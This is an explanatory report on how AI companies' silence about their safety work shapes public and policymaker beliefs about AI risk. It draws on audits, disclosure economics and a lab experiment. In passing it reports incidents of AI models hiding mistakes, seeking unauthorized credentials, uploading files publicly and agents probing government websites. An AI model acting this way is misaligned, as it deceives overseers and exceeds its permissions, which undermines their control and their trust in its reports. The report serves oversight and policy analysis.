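# How AI Companies' Silence About Safety Work Affects Public and Policymaker Beliefs About AI Risk

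## What AI labs keep quiet about, and which beliefs that could change

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, examine their own systems for danger. A lab's safety deliberations are the tests its staff run, the warnings they write, their disagreements about the results and their decisions, which occasionally include stopping work. Labs publish only some of this material. Silence, or nondisclosure, means not publishing information that a lab has, or that people believe it has, about these deliberations. It is unclear whether silence leaves outsiders more or less worried about an AI catastrophe than publication would, and the public and policymakers may react differently.

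OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the kind of episode that labs can keep quiet about. The company had trained a model for long-running tasks and opened it to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows the model through a whole task, and then restored limited access. People had to notice the failures, judge them bad enough for a pause, and decide when the fixes were good enough. Few outsiders would have had any way to know about this if OpenAI had not published it.

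Most of what labs routinely publish is in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card (or model card) accompanies a new model and reports its tests, limits and risks. A safety framework sets out which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one.

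Both kinds of document leave things out. Anthropic's system cards come out with each release and concentrate on what the model can do. According to the company, its *Risk Report* (2026) adds security controls and other safeguards, models that only its own staff use, and an overall judgment of each risk, so someone who reads only the system cards will miss these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use, which is where the long-running model failed. Neither kind of document normally records who inside the lab objected to a decision and what answer they got.

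### Five kinds of silence

The simplest way to keep quiet is to say nothing, which is often lawful in the United States. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors follows. Outsiders usually don't know there is anything to ask about. Sometimes they notice the silence because a promised report fails to appear or a company leaves a question unanswered. In September 2026 the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website, and that they appeared to come from OpenAI. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had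 not confirmed this, so readers learned of the allegation and the lack of confirmation at the same time.

Vague reassurance is a statement that all is well, given without evidence that outsiders can check. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, which it said was meant to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. That may be true, but a newspaper reader can't check it. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. His remark is just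 as vague but not reassuring, so vagueness alone doesn't determine whether a listener becomes more or less worried.

In a partial disclosure, a lab announces an event or a finding but withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and gave the vague reassurance that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had "rattled markets" by then. The missing details weren't necessarily the cause, since conflicting warnings are unsettling anyway and publishing the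 attack method might have rattled markets much more. In a smaller example, one entry in the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which tells readers that an appendix was withheld and where it belongs, but nothing else about it.

Late disclosure means publishing after a delay that the audience did not choose. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* refers to behavior that the company observed "in the last six months". They could both be right if staff spotted some of the behavior long after it happened. The date of discovery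 matters because a lab cannot keep quiet about an incident it does not yet know about. For future incidents, OpenAI set a target of six business days for those that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases that involve other companies.

Finally, a lab can use contracts to forbid staff to disclose what they know or to criticize the company after they leave. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic put concealed clauses of this kind into severance agreements and backed off only after the public had criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. The essay relies on former employees' accounts, and its author clearly opposes the company, so it is better evidence that the accusation was made than that it is true. Unlike the other kinds of silence, these contracts restrict what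 people with inside knowledge can say even after they leave. If the clause is itself secret, outsiders may take former employees' silence as a sign that there was nothing to report.

### Why labs withhold, and why critics are suspicious

The cryptography statement contains the best case for withholding details. The weak systems are still in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own to newer standards until the first half of 2027. Until others have moved too, publishing the method would help attackers. Alongside this concern about misuse, labs have a similar one about their own security, because a full account of how a company guards its models or monitors its agents would help anyone trying to get past those defenses. OpenAI's reporting rules allow for both concerns because, as Fried and Sabin note, security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay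 the release of an incident's details.

Competition is a less comfortable reason for companies' silence. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed, and that commercial considerations often make it hard for companies to share their risk assessments. They accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, but add that secrecy can also conceal problematic practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. They do not say the same about secrecy around safety tests, though it is hard to see why this would be true only of data.

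Legal risk encourages AI companies to say little about their safeguards, but silence can carry legal risk too. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut such claims. Merken and Scarcella point out that the agency could also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known dangers.

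A lab could argue that employees share more bad news when it promises not to publish it, though it is hard to find a source that makes this argument. An employee who expects her warning to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit may soften it, or give it aloud and leave no record. US law lets federal agencies withhold some internal advice for much the same reason. Under OpenAI's new rules, employees who want an incident disclosed and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. That process stays inside the company, so the public sees only the outcome of the disagreement.

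Critics point out that the company itself judges when these reasons apply. In September 2026 City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accusing both leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking only for himself, said that developers think the systems they build might wipe out humanity, and that they carry on partly because of commercial pressure. Both complaints are about racing rather than any particular hidden result, so their connection to silence is an inference. If commercial pressure is strong enough to keep a company building something that its own staff think might kill everyone, it may also be strong enough to make the company withhold an awkward test result.

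An older, more specific complaint dates from OpenAI's revision of its safety framework in April 2025, when a critic wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). Others objected that the framework no longer listed persuasion among the dangers it addressed. The document was public all along, so the charge was that OpenAI had changed it without drawing attention to this. The same critic was glad overall to see the update and thought it had probably taken a lot of work.

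Outsiders have difficulty settling these disputes, because they would generally have to see what a lab withheld to know whether it was right to withhold it. They therefore rely on what they already think of the company.

### Four beliefs that can come apart

"Worried about AI" covers several beliefs, and silence could shift them in different directions. Awareness is knowing that a particular danger exists. Perceived catastrophic risk is how likely, and how severe, a person thinks a very large AI-caused disaster would be. Trust in the company is confidence that it is honest and competent. Support for regulation is wanting governments to constrain the company.

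*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on public attitudes, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. It finds general support for careful management and regulation of AI, low to middling trust in tech companies to govern themselves, and often limited trust in governments. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but they can also be more concerned about certain risks. None of this research tests how companies' silence affects beliefs, but it does show that one attitude can't safely be inferred from another.

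Perceived risk also depends on which AI systems and what time period people have in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told City AM that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but that the risk from current models remained low. Someone who hears only the first statement will form a very different belief from someone who hears only the second.

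Disclosure can also affect these beliefs differently. When OpenAI published its six incidents, Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Axios that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". A reader might reasonably become both more afraid of AI and more trusting of OpenAI. The effect on support for regulation is unclear, because the danger looks bigger but the company looks more willing to deal with it. A reader who notices a vague reassurance and doesn't believe it will trust the lab less, but her estimate of the risk of catastrophe may not change if she suspects the lab of hiding sloppy engineering or exaggerated product claims.

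Policymakers, too, can be aware of the alleged dangers of AI without seeing much risk or wanting to restrict the companies. Condon reports that in a single week of September 2026, President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information on AI dangers and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thought the fears were overblown.

A good deal of research on secrecy measures trust. Evidence that secrecy reduces trust in a company does not show that it also makes people expect a catastrophe, so any effect on perceived risk needs separate evidence.

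### Compared with what?

Silence amplifies perceived risk if it leaves people more worried than disclosure of the same facts would have, and dampens it if it leaves them less worried. Comparing people's worry before and after the silence therefore doesn't measure its effect.

Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, then raises it to 15 percent when she hears that a lab has refused to release a test report. If reading the report would have raised her estimate to 30 percent, the lab's silence dampened her worry by 15 percentage points, even though her worry rose by 5. If the report would instead have lowered her estimate to 8 percent, the silence amplified her worry.

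The direction in which silence shifts beliefs therefore depends on whether the hidden facts are alarming and whether anyone notices that something is missing. Facts are alarming to a given audience if learning them would raise that audience's estimate of AI risk.

| | Nobody notices the silence | The audience notices the silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden facts are alarming** | Dampens. People keep an estimate that disclosure would have raised. | Either way. It dampens if people imagine something milder than the truth, and amplifies if they imagine something worse. |
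| **Hidden facts are reassuring** | Amplifies, often slightly. People keep an estimate that disclosure would have lowered. | Usually amplifies. The old worry stays and suspicion may add to it, unless people read the silence as a good sign. |

The left-hand column follows from the definitions, provided that nothing else changes people's minds in the meantime. The right-hand column is an empirical matter, because it depends on what people infer when they catch a company keeping quiet. Nobody can observe the same audience both learning a fact and not learning it, and no known experiment has randomly varied an AI lab's silence. The evidence has to come from related cases, such as laboratory experiments with disclosure games, studies of rumor, and surveys about government secrecy.

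The same fact can also fall in different rows for different people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates the risk that its models sabotage the organizations using them as "very low but not negligible". That rating would frighten someone who had never imagined such sabotage, but might comfort someone who shares Hubinger's forecast.

A lab can also be silent toward one audience while it talks to another. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to tell everyone else and when. OpenAI also warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had probed. For a time, the officials concerned knew about these problems and the public did not know they existed. The public and policymakers can then form different beliefs about the danger, even if they would react to the same information in the same way.

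## Audits of company documents: how much is disclosed

One way to measure companies' silence is to read what they publish and note which subjects they never mention. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 of the world's largest companies. It covers the 100 with the highest stock-market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, along with policies, sustainability reports and web pages that discuss AI risk. They searched these for 165 terms and used a language model to label the matching passages. Human reviewers then decided which of 24 AI risks each company had acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized somewhere that the risk exists or matters, even if it didn't describe a response.

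Even by that lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70. Of the top 100, 41 companies mentioned discrimination and 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks. Four mentioned dangerous capabilities, which make an AI system more able to cause mass harm, and two mentioned misalignment. None mentioned the risk that developers race each other at the expense of safety.

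Saeri and colleagues compared these counts with ratings from 272 experts on AI risk and found no correlation between a risk's rated severity and the number of companies that acknowledged it. The estimate was −0.16, but with only 23 risks, the interval around it runs from −0.54 to 0.28, which is too wide to show that fewer companies acknowledge the more severe risks.

Most of the 200 are businesses such as banks, drug makers and manufacturers, and few would expect them to discuss misalignment. The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI are more relevant. Eleven of them (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination, and two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment.

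These 13 companies do not represent the leading AI labs well, though. The team sampled only publicly listed companies, which excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It also excluded model cards, where a developer would most naturally report misaligned behavior found in testing. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are in the sample, but a misalignment test that either published only in a model card would not have counted. The 15 percent therefore measures how often these firms raise misalignment in their corporate documents, and they may publish more about it elsewhere.

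The need to keep secrets from attackers doesn't explain the gap between 85 and 15 percent because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can say that a risk is relevant without describing its defenses. They suggest that companies report the risks that threaten their own finances and neglect those that harm everyone else. This explanation fits the pattern, although the researchers did not ask any company why it left a subject out.

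### White House commitments and safety frameworks

Other audits include the unlisted labs and address narrower questions. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for danger, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where they found evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the points. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy".

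The average score was 53 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Companies averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The second-weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. No company earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

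A zero here does not mean a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and some signatories hardly develop models at all, so they have few model weights to protect. The highest score, 92 percent for marking AI-made audio and images, is somewhat inflated because companies that make neither passed automatically.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies say they will do in future. It scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent.

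| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | not a signatory | 24% |
| xAI | not a signatory | 16% |
| Magic | not a signatory | 11% |
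| Naver | not a signatory | 10% |

The remaining White House signatories were IBM (53 percent), Salesforce (50), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37 each) and Apple (13).

The White House scores in the table reflect whether any adequate public evidence exists, so OpenAI's 83 percent does not mean that it keeps 83 percent of its promises. Its framework score of about a third is measured against a standard that Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would still reach only 54 percent. The scorers disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third, so they have a stake in that result.

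The lowest-scoring items are more informative than the totals. No framework scored above 10 percent for committing to look for unknown kinds of danger, and none reached 25 percent for stating how much risk the company is willing to accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. A careful reader may still not know what the company would do after an alarming test, or who could overrule whom.

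Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Critics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's April 2025 revision.

Their scores predate some changes, including the new version of Anthropic's policy released in February 2026. In the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), invited experts grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development.

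The index grades openness separately from safety. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks. On the same two measures, OpenAI received a B− and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B− and a D. These grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. If they are roughly right, even the more open labs are poorly prepared for a catastrophe, and disclosing that more fully might well alarm people.

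### How the transparency scores have moved

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from the data and computing power behind a model to how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

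The large drop in 2025 reflects changes in the index as well as in the companies. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several of the others became stricter, and four of the companies were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the university center that runs the project. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM rose to 95, the highest score so far.

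Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact are better evidence that disclosure has declined. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This made the company less transparent, although the missing information has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Five of the index's 100 indicators cover a model's risks and another five cover the measures taken against them, so readers can learn little about a company's safety deliberations from its total score. The individual results are more informative. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues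 suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while publishing risk results may expose a company to lawsuits.

xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, another summary of the 2025 index, reports that they share no information about their models' risks or how they reduce them. Yet Stelling and colleagues single out xAI's safety framework as one of only two that set out concrete threat scenarios. Whether a company counts as silent can depend on which of its documents an audit includes, and when.

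The index also offers some evidence that companies had information they hadn't published. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to fill in reports, instead of relying only on public information. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise. Disclosure about the security of model weights also seems to have grown when companies were asked. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence of such security for 11 of 16 companies, but 8 of 13 described their measures in the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues credit this partly to disclosures that the index prompted. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, some companies seem to have been silent simply because nobody had asked them in a way that made answering worthwhile.

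### Can outsiders tell a careful silent company from a careless one?

Saeri and colleagues argue that because so few companies report publicly, outsiders can't distinguish a company that manages its AI risks well but doesn't disclose it from one that doesn't manage them at all.

Documents obviously can't distinguish between two companies that publish nothing, and silence is weak evidence about whether a company is careful when few companies report. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and only the careful ones can produce convincing evidence of their care. If 10 of them publish it, 190 companies stay silent, 90 of which are careful. An outsider should then put the chance that a silent company is careful at 47 percent, barely less than the 50 percent she started with. If 90 of the careful companies publish, only 10 of the 110 silent ones are careful, and the chance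 falls to 9 percent. Silence is strong evidence of carelessness only when careful companies usually publish, an idea that disclosure theory develops further. Because 11 of the 13 general-purpose developers did not acknowledge misalignment, the omission is very weak evidence about any one of them.

Besides reading company documents, outsiders can test a released model, watch for accidents and listen to former employees. Some officials also see incident reports. Saeri and colleagues note that the European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports confidential. An official who has read these reports may see clear differences between two labs that look identical to a voter. Most legislators probably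 know about as much as the voter does.

Readers can't reliably identify careful companies by what they publish either. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce, so a reader can't judge whether the measure is adequate. A company can also publish a good policy and not follow it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

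Saeri and colleagues conclude that current disclosure is not enough to build the trust of the public and regulators. They may be right, but they measured only what companies wrote. None of the audits surveyed readers, so they can't show whether an omission made anyone more or less afraid of a catastrophe. They also can't show whether the missing facts are alarming. A company that publishes nothing on misalignment may have tested for it and found nothing, tested for it and found something, or never tested for it.

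Audits can, however, make people notice a silence they would otherwise have missed. Few people would notice that an annual report omits a subject, but many more might see a headline about AI companies retreating from their safety pledges. Policymakers may also use the details. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of their index influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, though they have an interest in claiming that influence. Legislators who demand information also haven't necessarily concluded that it will be frightening.

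## Disclosure theory and its laboratory test

An outsider who learns from an audit that a lab has published nothing about misalignment still has to interpret that silence. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Their best-known result is that silence doesn't help the seller, because a sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything left unsaid. If AI labs and their audiences behaved this way, silence would be about as informative as a published report.

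### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

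The same reasoning works for labs. Suppose each lab has one internal safety finding with a rating from 1 (very alarming) to 5 (very reassuring), and all five ratings are equally common. A lab can publish its finding or keep quiet, and it wants outsiders to believe that the rating is high. If outsiders start by treating a silent lab as average, which means a 3, the following happens:

1. Labs with a 4 or a 5 publish, because outsiders would otherwise underrate them.
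2. The silent labs now have a 1, a 2 or a 3, which averages 2. Outsiders work this out, so labs with a 3 publish.
3. The silent labs now have a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so labs with a 2 publish.
4. Only labs with a 1 are still silent, and outsiders know it.

Economists call this unraveling. A lab with a 1 gains nothing by hiding it, because everyone guesses the number anyway. Under full unraveling, outsiders who notice the silence may become more worried, but they end up exactly as worried as the published finding would have made them.

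Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a customer, whose attitude he called "extreme skepticism". He suggested that similar games could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. He also acknowledged that the customer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something, as if she could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Few people outside an AI lab can detect when the lab is withholding something.

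In another version of Milgrom's game, the customer has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favorable ones, and she assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the worst thing he told her. This version may better describe a legislator who has ten minutes for a long system card. Nobody could tell her everything in that time, so she can't treat every omission as a sign of wrongdoing, but she shouldn't assume that the rest is as good as the highlights.

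### Do AI labs meet the assumptions?

Unraveling occurs only if outsiders can check the findings, disclosure costs little, and everyone knows the sender is informed. AI labs only partly meet these conditions.

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't. A test score for a released model is more like the diamond's weight, because outsiders can often rerun the test. A lab's statement that its staff examined an unreleased model and found nothing worrying is more like the doctor's claim. A lab with a 1 could make the same statement as a lab with a 5, so the lab with a 5 can't set itself apart by speaking, and unraveling stops at its first step.

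Disclosure also has drawbacks, such as helping attackers and competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which publishing costs a firm a fixed amount. Suppose publishing leaves a lab worse off by the equivalent of 1.25 points on the five-point scale. Labs with a 5 publish, and then labs with a 4 do too, which leaves a silent group that averages 2. The unraveling stops there because a lab with a 3 would end up with only 1.75 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and let outsiders assume it has a 2.

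A silent lab may be withholding very alarming findings or middling ones. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, writes that traders can't be sure whether a firm withheld bad news or good news. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that a higher disclosure cost raises the threshold news must meet before a firm will publish it. Imprecise information also raises the threshold, because withholding it does the firm less harm. A lab with imprecise safety tests therefore has another reason to withhold the results.

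Smith mentions the common criticism that Verrecchia's model treats the cost of disclosure as independent of what the firm knows. For an AI lab, that cost often does depend on what the lab knows. Publishing a method for breaking widely used cryptography would be dangerous, but reporting that a model failed to break any would help attackers very little. Outsiders who understand this should treat silence on security grounds as a somewhat bad sign, even when the lab is right to keep quiet.

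Labs most clearly fail the condition that others know they have information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Investors then can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

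Suppose half of all labs never ran the test, and that these labs are no safer or more dangerous than average. Labs with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. Outsiders who reason correctly will put a silent lab at about 2.6, which is better than a lab with a 2 could do by publishing. If only one lab in ten had skipped the test, outsiders would put a silent lab at about 1.7, and labs with a 2 would publish. (Both figures are invented illustrations, like the cost of 1.25.)

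In Dye's model, a company with no news isn't hiding anything, but a lab that has never tested for misalignment may worry people more than one that tested and found a small problem. Labs may also have a reason not to test. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on their products so that nobody can later demand it.

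In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye shows that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Policymakers could therefore learn more from a lab's silence than members of the public who have never heard of its tests. An official who knows that a lab ran a particular test can ask for the result and draw a conclusion if the lab doesn't provide it. A rule requiring labs to list the tests they ran would therefore make their silence about results more revealing, even if they could keep every result to themselves.

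Smith recommends Verrecchia's model for cases where managers clearly have the information and Dye's for cases where this is unclear, such as clinical trials whose results arrive at unknown times. Both kinds of case arise at AI labs. If a safety framework commits a lab to a test before release, outsiders can presume after the release that the lab has a result. But outsiders cannot know when the lab's staff will come across something like the failures in OpenAI's long-running model.

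Finally, the derivation assumes the sender always wants the audience to believe the same thing. A lab that finds a dangerous capability may want regulators to think the danger is small but investors to think the model is powerful. It might therefore publish an alarming finding that a drug maker in the same position would withhold.

### What routine silence tells an outsider

Silence is weak evidence when labs with nothing to hide are often silent too. Suppose 20 out of 100 labs have a serious internal finding, and 90 percent of those 20 keep quiet, as do 60 percent of the other 80. That makes 18 silent labs with a serious finding and 48 without one. An outsider who notices that a lab is silent should then put the chance of a serious finding at 18 out of 66, or 27 percent, which is only slightly above the 20 percent she started with.

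If only 10 percent of the labs without a finding keep quiet, they add 8 silent labs instead of 48. The chance that a silent lab has a finding then rises to 18 out of 26, or 69 percent.

Most labs are silent about most of their safety deliberations, so the 27 percent case is probably closer to the truth, and their silence should change a careful outsider's beliefs very little. Labs may have reason to stay silent. Jin and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Grubb in which a firm withholds even good news because publishing it now would make later silence harder to explain. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to report some incidents within six business days. If it does so consistently, people will have more reason to ask questions when a report is missing.

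In this example, silence doesn't change outsiders' average level of worry. If the 66 silent labs had published, outsiders would have put the chance of a serious finding at 100 percent for 18 of them and at zero for the other 48. Silence lowers that estimate by 73 percentage points for each of the 18 and raises it by 27 points for each of the 48, so the effects cancel out. Smith makes the same point about investors, noting that disclosure doesn't change a firm's expected price in these models.

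So if people reason correctly, silence makes them wrong about particular labs but doesn't change how worried they are on average. It changes the average only if people misjudge what silence means or react to it in some way other than inference, such as with anger. They could misjudge it in either direction. Someone who imagines that honest companies nearly always publish will estimate 69 percent when the right answer is 27, while someone who thinks silence is unrelated to what a lab has found will stay at 20.

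### The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin

Jin and colleagues tested which mistake people make. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed from round to round. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or not report it. If the sender didn't report it, the message area on the other player's screen stayed blank, and the instructions explained that this could only mean the sender had chosen not to report. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number to the nearest half.

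The receiver earned 110 − 20 × |guess − number|¹·⁴ units of experimental currency, and the sender earned 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|¹·⁴. The receiver therefore earned the most by guessing correctly, while the sender wanted a high guess whatever the true number. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 units, a guess of 3 earned her about 57, and a guess of 1 lost her about 29. The players saw the payoffs in a table on their screens, so they didn't need the formulas.

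The 324 players completed 7,290 pairings. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90 percent of the time and a 3 about 81 percent of the time. They reported a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time and a 1 only 11.0 percent. Under the theory, senders should always report a 2, but they may report a 1 at any rate, since they lose nothing by reporting it.

Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In one, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In another, roles changed at random, again without feedback. In the third, roles changed and both players saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

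| Version of the game | Players | True average when the sender was silent | Average guess | Guess too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 114 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.51 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 120 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.48 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 90 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.22 |

Receivers did treat silence as bad news. At the start of a round they had no reason to guess anything but 3, and after silence they guessed about 2.2 or 2.3, which was still too high. If a low number stands for an alarming safety finding, silence made them more worried than they had been at the start of the round but less worried than the truth would have made them, by about an eighth of the scale in the versions without feedback.

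The effect varied by sender. In the fixed-role version, guesses about silent senders were on average 1.1 too high when the sender had a 1 and 0.7 too low when the sender had a 3. Silence therefore amplified worry about senders who had a decent number and didn't report it. It dampened worry overall because about 84 percent of the silences in that version concealed a 1 or a 2.

### Why receivers were too trusting

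After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had done. Senders knew roughly what receivers guessed after a silence. Without feedback, that guess was above 2, so a sender with a 2 was right to keep quiet. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders with a 2 had reported it 27 to 32 percent of the time, when the true rates were 42 to 50 percent. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2, which is the opposite of imagining that honest companies nearly always publish.

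Some receivers also guessed wrong even when the sender disclosed the number, perhaps out of confusion or because they wanted the sender to earn something. Jin and colleagues used these errors to estimate confusion and generosity, and found that the two together couldn't account for the high guesses after silence. Adding naivety about senders' motives explained the guesses much better. Most receivers appeared either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all, so the average of 2.2 describes few of them. If the audience for AI companies is similar, a mild average reaction to a company's silence could combine many people who ignore it with some who take it very seriously.

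Larger rewards made no clear difference. When 57 receivers made one more guess for ten times the usual stakes, they fell about as far short of the best possible earnings as before. The result was also much the same with ten possible numbers instead of five, and among 212 players at New York University.

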